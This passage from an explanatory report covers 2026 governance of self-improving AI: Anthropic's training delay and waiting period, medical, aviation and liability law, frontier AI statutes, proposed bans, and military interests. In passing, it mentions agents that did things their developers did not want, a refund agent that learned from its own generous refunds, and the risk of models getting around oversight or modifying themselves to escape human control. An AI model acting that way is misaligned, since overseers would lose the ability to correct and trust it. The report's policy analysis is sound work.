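Amodei said that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the delay to pretraining. The company used the time to strengthen its defences. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

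A large exception to the 14-day wait lets Anthropic use a new model for research on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic may also use its previous model for any research, so it loses only the extra progress the new model would have added. Suppose the old model lets Anthropic work at twice its historical pace, and the new one would raise this to 2.2 times. Waiting 14 days would then lose 2.8 days of progress at the historical pace. If the new model would raise the pace to four times, the wait would lose 28 days.

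The company therefore gives up little by waiting while each model is only slightly better than the last, but it would give up much more if self-improvement took off. A delay would be most useful then, but the company would also have the most reason to abandon it. Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days and wants Congress to impose it on every frontier developer. The next section covers this proposal alongside the laws.

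The six-week delay to pretraining probably sets Anthropic back more, because rivals are only a few months apart and Anthropic took this step alone. But its other research can continue during the delay, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress.

### One day on the stock market

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, so investors could react at once. In early trading on 30 November the shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85. The week before, they had fallen below the initial price of $83.

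The rise is very weak evidence that investors reward restraint. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The price had also been unsteady since the listing, so a large movement on any one day was not surprising.

Investors could also have learned of the longest delay before buying shares, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. The company listed this among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

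Even if the announcement did cause the rise, investors may have thought that safer models would sell better, that Congress would soon restrain Anthropic's rivals too, or that the delay was shorter than they had feared. The rise shows only that the announcement did not set off an obvious sell-off.

### Whether restraint serves the leading firms

Tech Trenches argues that these announcements are mainly good publicity. AI companies have warned for years that their technology is dangerous and asked for regulation, and the warnings also advertise its power. Anthropic described the same delay as a risk before its listing and as leadership afterwards. Meanwhile, companies kept releasing the products that earned money, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

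The essay's strongest point is that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities, and the two can be hard to separate. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training data and environments to make its models better aligned, but the same improvements might well make them more capable.

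The charge also has an economic version, in which leading firms ask for rules that keep smaller ones out. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and waiting periods more easily than a start-up can. A uniform wait would also make it harder for a company in second place to overtake the leader quickly.

But parts of the record are hard to explain as publicity. A false statement in a prospectus exposes a company to legal action, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move its schedule. Anthropic also invited METR to examine its research. Two weeks before selling shares to the public, it let METR publish the conclusion that the company was going twice as fast and that its own risk report had understated this. Investors may have welcomed news of faster progress, but a company concerned only with appearing cautious would have had little reason to let METR publish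 it.

A waiting period can reduce the chance of a disaster even if it also helps the company that suggested it. But suspicion about the company's motives is a good reason to have someone else check that it observes the delay. Amodei proposes independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. An evaluator who saw the computing logs could tell whether anyone had used a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days, though it would be harder to judge whether a project counted as safety work.

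### Incidents, conscience, regulation and profit

Incidents have the clearest effect. The broadest known halts to internal work, OpenAI's in August and September and Anthropic's in August, all came after agents had done something their developers did not want. These halts were mostly short or limited to the riskiest work. The pattern supports the idea that companies stop when a danger becomes visible, but it gives little reassurance about a first accident too large to recover from.

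In Tan's model, warning shots do not stop a race unless they change the payoffs. The events of 2026 partly fit this prediction. Rivals kept releasing models, but the incidents made individual companies stop for a while, which would not be expected from the model. Those companies may have stopped because the incidents threatened the company responsible more than anyone else, through lost trust, lawsuits or further break-ins, whereas the catastrophe in Tan's model harms every competitor equally.

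The main evidence that conscience restrains AI companies is that Anthropic delayed Mythos and its next model. Amodei says the first delay gave up part of a valuable lead and that no incident preceded the second. Employees' consciences can also put commercial pressure on a company, because losing researchers over safety slows its work. But Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in February, which suggests that its willingness to stop depends on how close its rivals are.

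Profit can also explain part of the November delay. According to the prospectus, Anthropic wanted to protect its weights from theft, and those weights are among its most valuable property. Any company would have a reason to guard them better before training a more powerful model, whatever it thought about the public good. The alignment work is harder to explain by profit, though a more obedient model is also easier to sell.

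Expected regulation is the hardest motive to detect. The federal government was encouraging companies to police themselves, and several had signed a voluntary White House accord in September, so none faced an immediate order to stop. But METR's president gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident that month, and companies may have stopped partly to show that they did not need stricter rules. The public record does not show whether they did, because a sincere wish to prevent another incident would have led to the same decision.

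January 2027 may provide a better test, because Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if its safeguards are not ready. Extending it while a rival moves ahead would be hard to explain by profit alone, but any of the four motives could explain a decision to begin training on schedule.

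## Laws on systems that change after release

No law required AI companies to pause in 2026, but regulators had already decided how some other products may change after sale. American medical software may retrain itself within limits its maker sets in advance. European aviation guidance covers only software that no longer learns once in service. Laws on the largest AI models put far fewer limits on change. Several American politicians want to ban AI that improves itself.

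### Medicine and aviation

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The standard fee for the most common kind of clearance was about $26,000 in the fiscal year to September 2026, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review. If a diagnostic tool needed clearance for a new version every week, the fees would come to about $1.4 million a year, and the tool would have produced about twelve newer versions before the FDA decided on the first.

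A predetermined change control plan avoids most of this expense. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the listed changes without asking again. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, including updates that differ between hospitals. But the device must keep its intended use, and the company needs new clearance for any significant change outside the plan.

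This rule adds little burden for changes a company can describe beforehand and a heavy burden for the rest. Open-ended systems face the heavy burden almost by definition, because Hughes and colleagues describe them as continually producing things that are harder to predict. A plan suits a tool that keeps fitting the same model to new scans, but it would not suit one that invents new methods of diagnosis.

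Aviation rules are stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and stay frozen in service. A manufacturer can still collect flight data, train a new version on the ground and have the agency approve it. The guidance does not ban systems that keep learning in service, but manufacturers have no agreed way to show that such systems are safe. A company that wanted to sell one would have to work out the safety case with the regulator from scratch.

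### A diagnostic tool that retrains every week

Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung cancer on chest scans, and the software updates its own weights every week using cases that hospitals have confirmed. In its plan for the FDA, the company promises to keep the same type of scan, disease and patient group. A new version goes live only if it finds enough cancers in a test set without raising more false alarms.

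Collecting enough test cases soon becomes the main difficulty. If a version finds 95 per cent of 400 confirmed cancers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. Testing a new version on 400 fresh cases every week would take 20,800 cases a year. If the hospitals confirm only 50 a week, the company needs eight weeks to collect one set. It could reuse old cases, but repeatedly selecting versions on the same cases gradually fits them to those cases, and the score becomes less informative. The law may therefore allow weekly updates when the company has enough evidence for only one every two months.

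The plan also needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the version the FDA originally cleared. If the company instead compared each version only with the previous one, and ignored any loss smaller than 0.2 percentage points, the tool could get 10 points worse in a year without ever failing the test.

The EU's AI Act would class the same tool as high-risk, because EU law requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software of this kind. The maker would have to repeat that assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The maker could therefore reuse much of the plan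 it wrote for the FDA.

The AI Act adds a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Doctors who trust the lung-cancer tool might order biopsies mainly for the patients it flags. Cancers it missed would then go unconfirmed for months, and until then the tool would look correct in the training data. The Act requires the maker to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The maker could, for example, arrange follow-up scans for a random sample of patients the tool had cleared, but this would cost money and expose healthy people to some extra radiation.

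This rule describes the refund agent's fault almost exactly, since the agent learned from ratings that its own generous refunds had produced. But an ordinary customer-service agent is not high-risk under the Act, so the rule would not apply to it.

The rule also does not apply to the diagnostic tool yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, including AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed handling most of these duties through medical-device law instead. If that proposal is adopted, the tool might never be directly subject to them.

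### Who pays when an update injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows injured people to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, though a court may presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

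Under the old directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence would have helped makers of self-modifying products a great deal. The new directive removes it for defects that come from software, including updates, while the maker still controls the product. If a bad update in week 30 made the lung-cancer tool miss a tumour, the company could not escape liability by showing that the tool worked well when the hospital bought it.

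When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning. According to an explanatory passage in the directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This is the clearest legal support for the claim that the law punishes self-modification, because failing to foresee the behaviour is no excuse by itself.

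The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so a shop whose agent issues unwarranted refunds would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. This exemption may protect the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw. Makers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

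The directive covers some harm to outsiders, the externality described earlier, because the patient can sue the maker even though the hospital bought the tool. It does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because it doesn't require makers to carry insurance against a disaster whose damages exceed their assets.

### Rules for the largest developers

The medical rules depend on what a product is for, while laws on frontier developers depend mainly on the number of mathematical operations used to train a model.

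| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations that bring a model under the strictest rules | 10²⁵ or more, by presumption | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
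| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The main duties in the two state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws prohibits a model from modifying itself.

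For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. California's maximum would be a ten-thousandth of the $10 billion that the company in the earlier liability example expects to gain from a release. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and a withdrawal could cost the company more than any fine.

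SB 53 addresses internal use most directly. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. New York's final text borrows much of this approach. These duties make internal self-improvement more visible to officials, but a company that files its summaries on time may continue it.

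California also lets companies decide how much change matters. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it judges what is substantial by the method in its own framework. If a frontier developer released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, it would release about 1,750 a year. Each version might differ too little from the one before to need a report, even if the final version was very different from the first.

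*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compared specific rules with broad principles that let developers fill in the details. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to developers what they must do, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date faster than principles. Because regulators still understood the risks poorly, the paper recommended starting mostly with principles, provided that regulators and outsiders closely supervised how companies applied them.

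The state laws have adopted more of the flexibility than of the supervision. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may prepare one document for the law and another for real use. The separate framework suggests that the law had little effect on the policy Anthropic works by, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since lawyers have good reason to promise only what a statute requires.

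### Where the rules stop

The AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Its explanatory text also excludes a company's own model from the duties on general-purpose models if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might argue that using a model to design its successor is purely internal, but a regulator could answer that this work is essential to the next product. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, the Act is a weak deterrent to internal self-improvement before release.

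Open-source models also face lighter rules, although the European exemption does not cover those with systemic risk. A bigger problem is deciding who is responsible for a model after someone else changes it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than training a small adapter requires.

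Changes to memory or scaffold code don't count towards these computing thresholds, because they involve no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on coding tasks while its weights stayed fixed. Under a law that measures only training compute, the agent would count as the same model before and after that improvement.

The laws have also been enforced for too short a time to deter developers much. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so the first companies to risk a fine won't know how the Commission uses that power. California's law is less than a year older, and New York's has not taken effect yet.

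### Proposals aimed at self-improvement itself

Some American bills would treat self-modification as reason enough to regulate an AI system. The mildest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would create a federal programme to assess advanced systems, including any that might modify themselves to escape human control. The bill had not reached floor debate. Assessment would give officials evidence they now lack, but would not by itself stop a company from releasing such a system.

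#### Khanna's ban with liability

On 12 September 2026, the day Anthropic's Dario Amodei first called for a slower pace, Congressman Ro Khanna replied that his plan did not go nearly far enough. In a video quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI, and for mandatory liability and criminal penalties for people who create AI that does illegal things. The post that accompanied the video asked only for a "pause".

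The main objection to a ban on recursive self-improvement is that it must define which work it covers. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the term covers a broad range. At one end, companies have used AI for years to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently and to write code that filters data. At the other, a future model might build its successor with nobody involved. A ban on the whole range would stop ordinary programming at every AI company. If the ban covered only the far end, a company could avoid it by keeping one engineer nominally in charge.

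Liability avoids this problem because it depends on harm rather than on how a company built the system. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability and, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. But he would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, so a company that tested a self-modifying product carefully and was still surprised by it might owe nothing, whereas the European directive could make it pay.

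#### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause the development of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

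The bill's treatment of self-modification is less clear. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes the same ability as a warning sign. A ban would require a company to remove the ability, while a warning sign might only bring closer inspection. Casar's statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* is narrower still. In it, he promises to halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Read literally, this might not cover AI that develops new AI alongside humans, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI describe their current work.

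The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing chatbots arguably meet the first half of this definition already. The second half would help with self-modifying systems, because a company could not defend a model by citing its abilities at release if a simple change would make it meet the definition.

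The penalties are far heavier than any fine in force. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison could also deter executives whose firm has too little money to pay a court judgment.

Opponents mainly object that an American pause would not bind anyone else. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements and use export controls, but the pause would start first. The strength of this objection depends on how close foreign rivals are and whether they would slow down in response.

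The bill is also unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill could still influence companies if they expect a later Congress to revive it, but it gives them little reason to stop today.

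#### Amodei's waiting period

In June 2026 Amodei had already asked for mandatory government testing of several risks, among them automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. By November he had a more specific proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments, including before training and internal use;
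- mandatory testing and auditing;
- independent evaluators inside companies;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
- a slower pace at the frontier generally.

Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The speed limit is the only one of the main proposals that applies specifically to internal use. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

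Critics think the wait is too short. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the idea, but his group's model predicts that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

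As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delay depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If research runs at pace r₁ with the old model and r₂ with the new one, a wait of w days postpones the next model by

w × (1 − r₁/r₂)

provided that the next model takes longer than w days to build. With a 75-day wait, a new model that would raise the pace from 2 to 2.2 times the historical rate causes a delay of 7 days. One that would raise it from 2 to 8 times causes a delay of 56 days. However big the leap, the delay for each model can never exceed the wait itself.

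The words "significantly greater" could weaken the rule further, because a company might give its own researchers ten slightly better models in turn, none significantly better than the last, and never have to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the one the company's researchers were using when the previous wait ended.

Lifland would prefer a longer wait and limits on how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei instead favours blocking models that reach certain abilities but lack matching safeguards. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object that nobody can yet judge reliably which models are safe. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams, 2026). This objection applies less to a waiting period, which doesn't require anyone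 to judge whether the model is safe.

Others doubt that Anthropic wants the law that its chief executive describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that the only federal bill the company had backed was an October draft. The draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. One of Anthropic's senior lobbyists later promised to revise it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The draft is good evidence that a company's lobbying can differ from its essays, but it doesn't tell us whether the waiting period would work.

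#### OpenAI's adjustable limit

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. UA.News reports that a company would have to show it had protected itself against the risks of one level of ability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. The limits would rise as safety methods improved.

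OpenAI wants to measure ability by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One cause could be how they divide text into tokens. If one laboratory treats a word as a single token with a probability of one sixteenth, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits the word into two tokens with a probability of one quarter each, the word's total probability is the same but the perplexity is 4.

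The measure also misses most of the self-modification that companies already sell. An agent that writes itself new skills or rewrites its scaffold can become much more capable while its model's perplexity stays the same. The first and last versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, would have scored the same under a limit based on perplexity.

The main objection is that the limit would be voluntary. OpenAI argues that the whole industry needs common rules because careful companies will otherwise lose to careless ones, but its proposal doesn't define a role for the government or penalize companies that exceed the limit.

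## What governments have wanted from AI that improves itself

Governments regulate AI companies, but they also buy from them and compete with one another. An army wants its weapons to obey orders. A government may also want its country to have the world's best AI, and may fear that another country will lose control of a powerful system. Each of these three concerns affects self-modifying AI differently, though people often group them together as "what states want".

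| What a state wants | Effect on release | Effect on secret use |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon or tool it can control | Deters it, because the system would keep changing after its tests | Little effect, if the finished product has frozen weights |
| A lead over other countries | Deters sales abroad and publication of weights, which would help rivals | Encourages it, because faster research extends the lead |
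| No runaway system in a rival country | Deters it, if rivals hold back too | Deters it only if states can check on each other, and may otherwise encourage going first |

Supplying a system to an army counts as release here, because the army is outside the company that built it.

### Why a state might insist on control

An army needs every part of a unit, including its machines, to carry out orders. A weapon that has rewritten its own rules since the last exercise might fire even after a commander has ordered the unit to hold fire.

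Secrecy is another reason for caution. If an enemy captures a drone that has learned from a month of flights, the data in its memory may reveal where it went and what it was looking for. A drone that doesn't learn or record its flights would expose only what was stored on it at launch.

Rulers also want to keep their own power. A government gives up some of that power when it lets a machine it can't predict make decisions, or when it depends on a machine that a private company can alter or switch off.

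### Why rivalry might override this

Weapons have to work against opponents who adapt. Suppose an enemy changes its radio jamming every week, and an army needs four weeks to approve new drone software. If the army's drones can't learn between updates, they will always face jamming newer than anything in their training. A drone that retrained itself overnight might keep up, and a commander who is losing drones may accept some unpredictability in return.

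A state can also gain from self-improving AI without deploying self-modifying weapons. If AI speeds up AI research, the country whose companies use it most may get ahead in many kinds of weapon at once. A country that pauses alone could lose its lead. If it is four months ahead and pauses for six, its rival ends up two months ahead, provided the rival can keep up its pace without copying the leader. Fear of a rival's accident can add to the pressure to continue, as in Tan's race model, because a government that trusts its own engineers more would rather they develop the technology first.

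### Weapons that must pass their tests again

American policy on autonomous weapons mostly supports the first argument. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets guidelines to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as firing at the wrong target. People must be able to step in if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Scharre (2023), in his annotated copy of the text, notes a new requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology, which is often difficult with deep learning systems.

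The rule that matters most for self-modification requires a system to be tested again when the way it operates changes, for example because of machine learning. The new tests must show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains this rule in its primer on these weapons.

Suppose a drone retrained its target recognition every night and a full round of tests took a month. By the time the first version passed, there would be about thirty newer ones, all unapproved. The army could freeze the drone's software and update it every few months, but it could not let the drone learn continuously and still follow the rule.

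The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, however, and it exempts cyber weapons, the military systems most similar to today's self-modifying software agents. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence may waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Such a need is most likely to arise in a war with a close rival.

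The policy may have deterred more than intended. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version, describes an army colonel working on defences against drones. He thought the policy forbade him to add kinds of autonomy that it expressly exempted.

China has objected to self-modifying weapons more directly, though in a document that binds nobody. In 2022 it submitted a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons to United Nations talks in Geneva. The paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

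- it is lethal;
- it operates without human control for the whole of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it evolves, meaning that it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The last of these comes close to open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it. But the paper does not make clear whether one of these characteristics is enough to make a weapon unacceptable or whether it must have all five. If all five are required, a weapon that evolves but has an off switch would be acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so a ban on such weapons would require China to give up almost nothing.

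"Beyond human expectations" is also a flexible limit. An army that expects its drones to invent new tactics could argue that any tactic they invent is within expectations. The FDA's change plans for medical software avoid this problem because the company must list the permitted changes beforehand.

Both governments have therefore recognised the danger of a weapon that keeps learning after it is deployed. Neither document covers a model that stays in a laboratory and helps to design the next one.

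### What the American government asks of its suppliers

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that agencies must remove barriers to adoption and get quick access to the most advanced models. The AI they rely on must also be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum thus treats gaining a national lead in AI and keeping AI obedient as compatible goals.

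The directive also tries to stop companies from keeping control of what they sell. Agencies must use contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system. According to the White House's summary, as reported in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026), nobody may do these things "without prior approval" to a system that American forces depend on.

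This condition would rule out some of the self-modifying products already on sale. Cursor can replace the weights of its programming model every five hours, so a military customer would have to approve each material change or refuse the updates. The wording is aimed at outsiders, so it is less clear how it applies to a system that modifies itself, but the demand for controllable AI would probably cover such a system.

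The condition also reduces safety, because a supplier that found a dangerous fault in a military system would need the customer's permission to correct the fault or switch the system off. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because it still controlled the model. Requiring permission is sensible if a company interfering in a war is a greater danger than the system itself, but otherwise it removes a safeguard.

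The government probably had its recent dispute with Anthropic in mind. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

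That dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, not about self-modification. But the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that refused to let the military run its model in a loop that retrains it might face the same penalty. A state that wants control can therefore make suppliers less willing to restrict self-modification, even as it limits how independently AI can act.

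Some commanders are more cautious than the politicians. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations.

### Plans for more autonomy

Other American plans go in the opposite direction from the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance envisages a shift from a person starting an action to AI starting it while a person monitors. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

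Here an official document makes the rivalry argument, and applies it to the kind of control that armies are supposed to value most. But the same guidance warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The passage also predicts what the military may need later and does not authorize anyone to build it.

In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December, an internal memo had set deadlines for organising it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command with its own leaders and budget will have a lasting reason to ask for more autonomous weapons.

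Even so, an autonomous weapon does not need to modify itself. A drone can choose its own targets using weights fixed at the factory. Armies have good reason to prefer fixed weights, because they can test one version thoroughly and make thousands of copies. These plans weaken the claim that states will always keep a person in charge, but they are poor evidence that states want weapons that modify themselves.

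The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by early September. An update could relax human supervision without changing the testing rule, but weakening the testing rule would do far more to allow weapons that learn in service.

### Keeping the models at home

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum directed agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. That same month, the American government ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

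A restriction on foreigners fits better with a wish to keep the technology than with fear of it. If officials thought the models were too dangerous for anyone to use, they would have had reason to restrict Americans too. Instead, the government was telling its own agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. Its June executive order on the most advanced models set up only voluntary oversight, according to Mondaq.

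Officials may also have thought the models were safe in American hands but dangerous in others, for instance because a foreign intelligence service could use them to break into computers. That caution is about who uses a model, and it gives no reason to stop the model from improving itself.

Restrictions of this kind can still deter some releases. A company can try to check where its customers are when it offers a model over the internet, but it can't control who downloads published weights. A government that wants to keep a lead should therefore dislike open publication of its best models, including any that modify themselves. Without open publication, far fewer people would have a copy to experiment with.

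A company that cannot sell its best model abroad can still use it internally to build the next one, and the government gains from the result. Keeping this work secret protects the lead over rivals and hides the research from outsiders who might object.

### The leaders' call for control

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists their three requests:

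- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability.

The statement requires AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control". It does not mention self-improvement, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not explicitly call for a slowdown. Tests before deployment would come too late to affect a model that a company already uses in-house, unless "deployment" includes internal use.

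The third request could matter more. If the ability to automate AI research were one of the thresholds, states would have to meet before a system with that ability had spread. However, the wording "explore creating" does not oblige them to set up the institution.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign, and that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at first, so the countries with the most powerful AI companies were missing. Those that signed, such as Norway, Kenya and Singapore, have little chance of leading AI development and would suffer along with everyone else if a leading country had an accident. They don't want a runaway system in another country, and they give up little by showing restraint. Their support is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but it doesn't show what they would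 do if they were ahead.

Within days, campaigners called for limits on recursive self-improvement, which the leaders' statement had not named. *Statement on RSI 2026*, published on 24 September by the group AI Safety Connect (2026) and two other organisations, urged governments to impose such limits. *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel's (2026) response to the leaders' statement on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, demanded immediate limits on companies' use of the practice.

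### Trump, the accord and the talks with China

Trump refused to slow AI throughout that month. He vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the industry, and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

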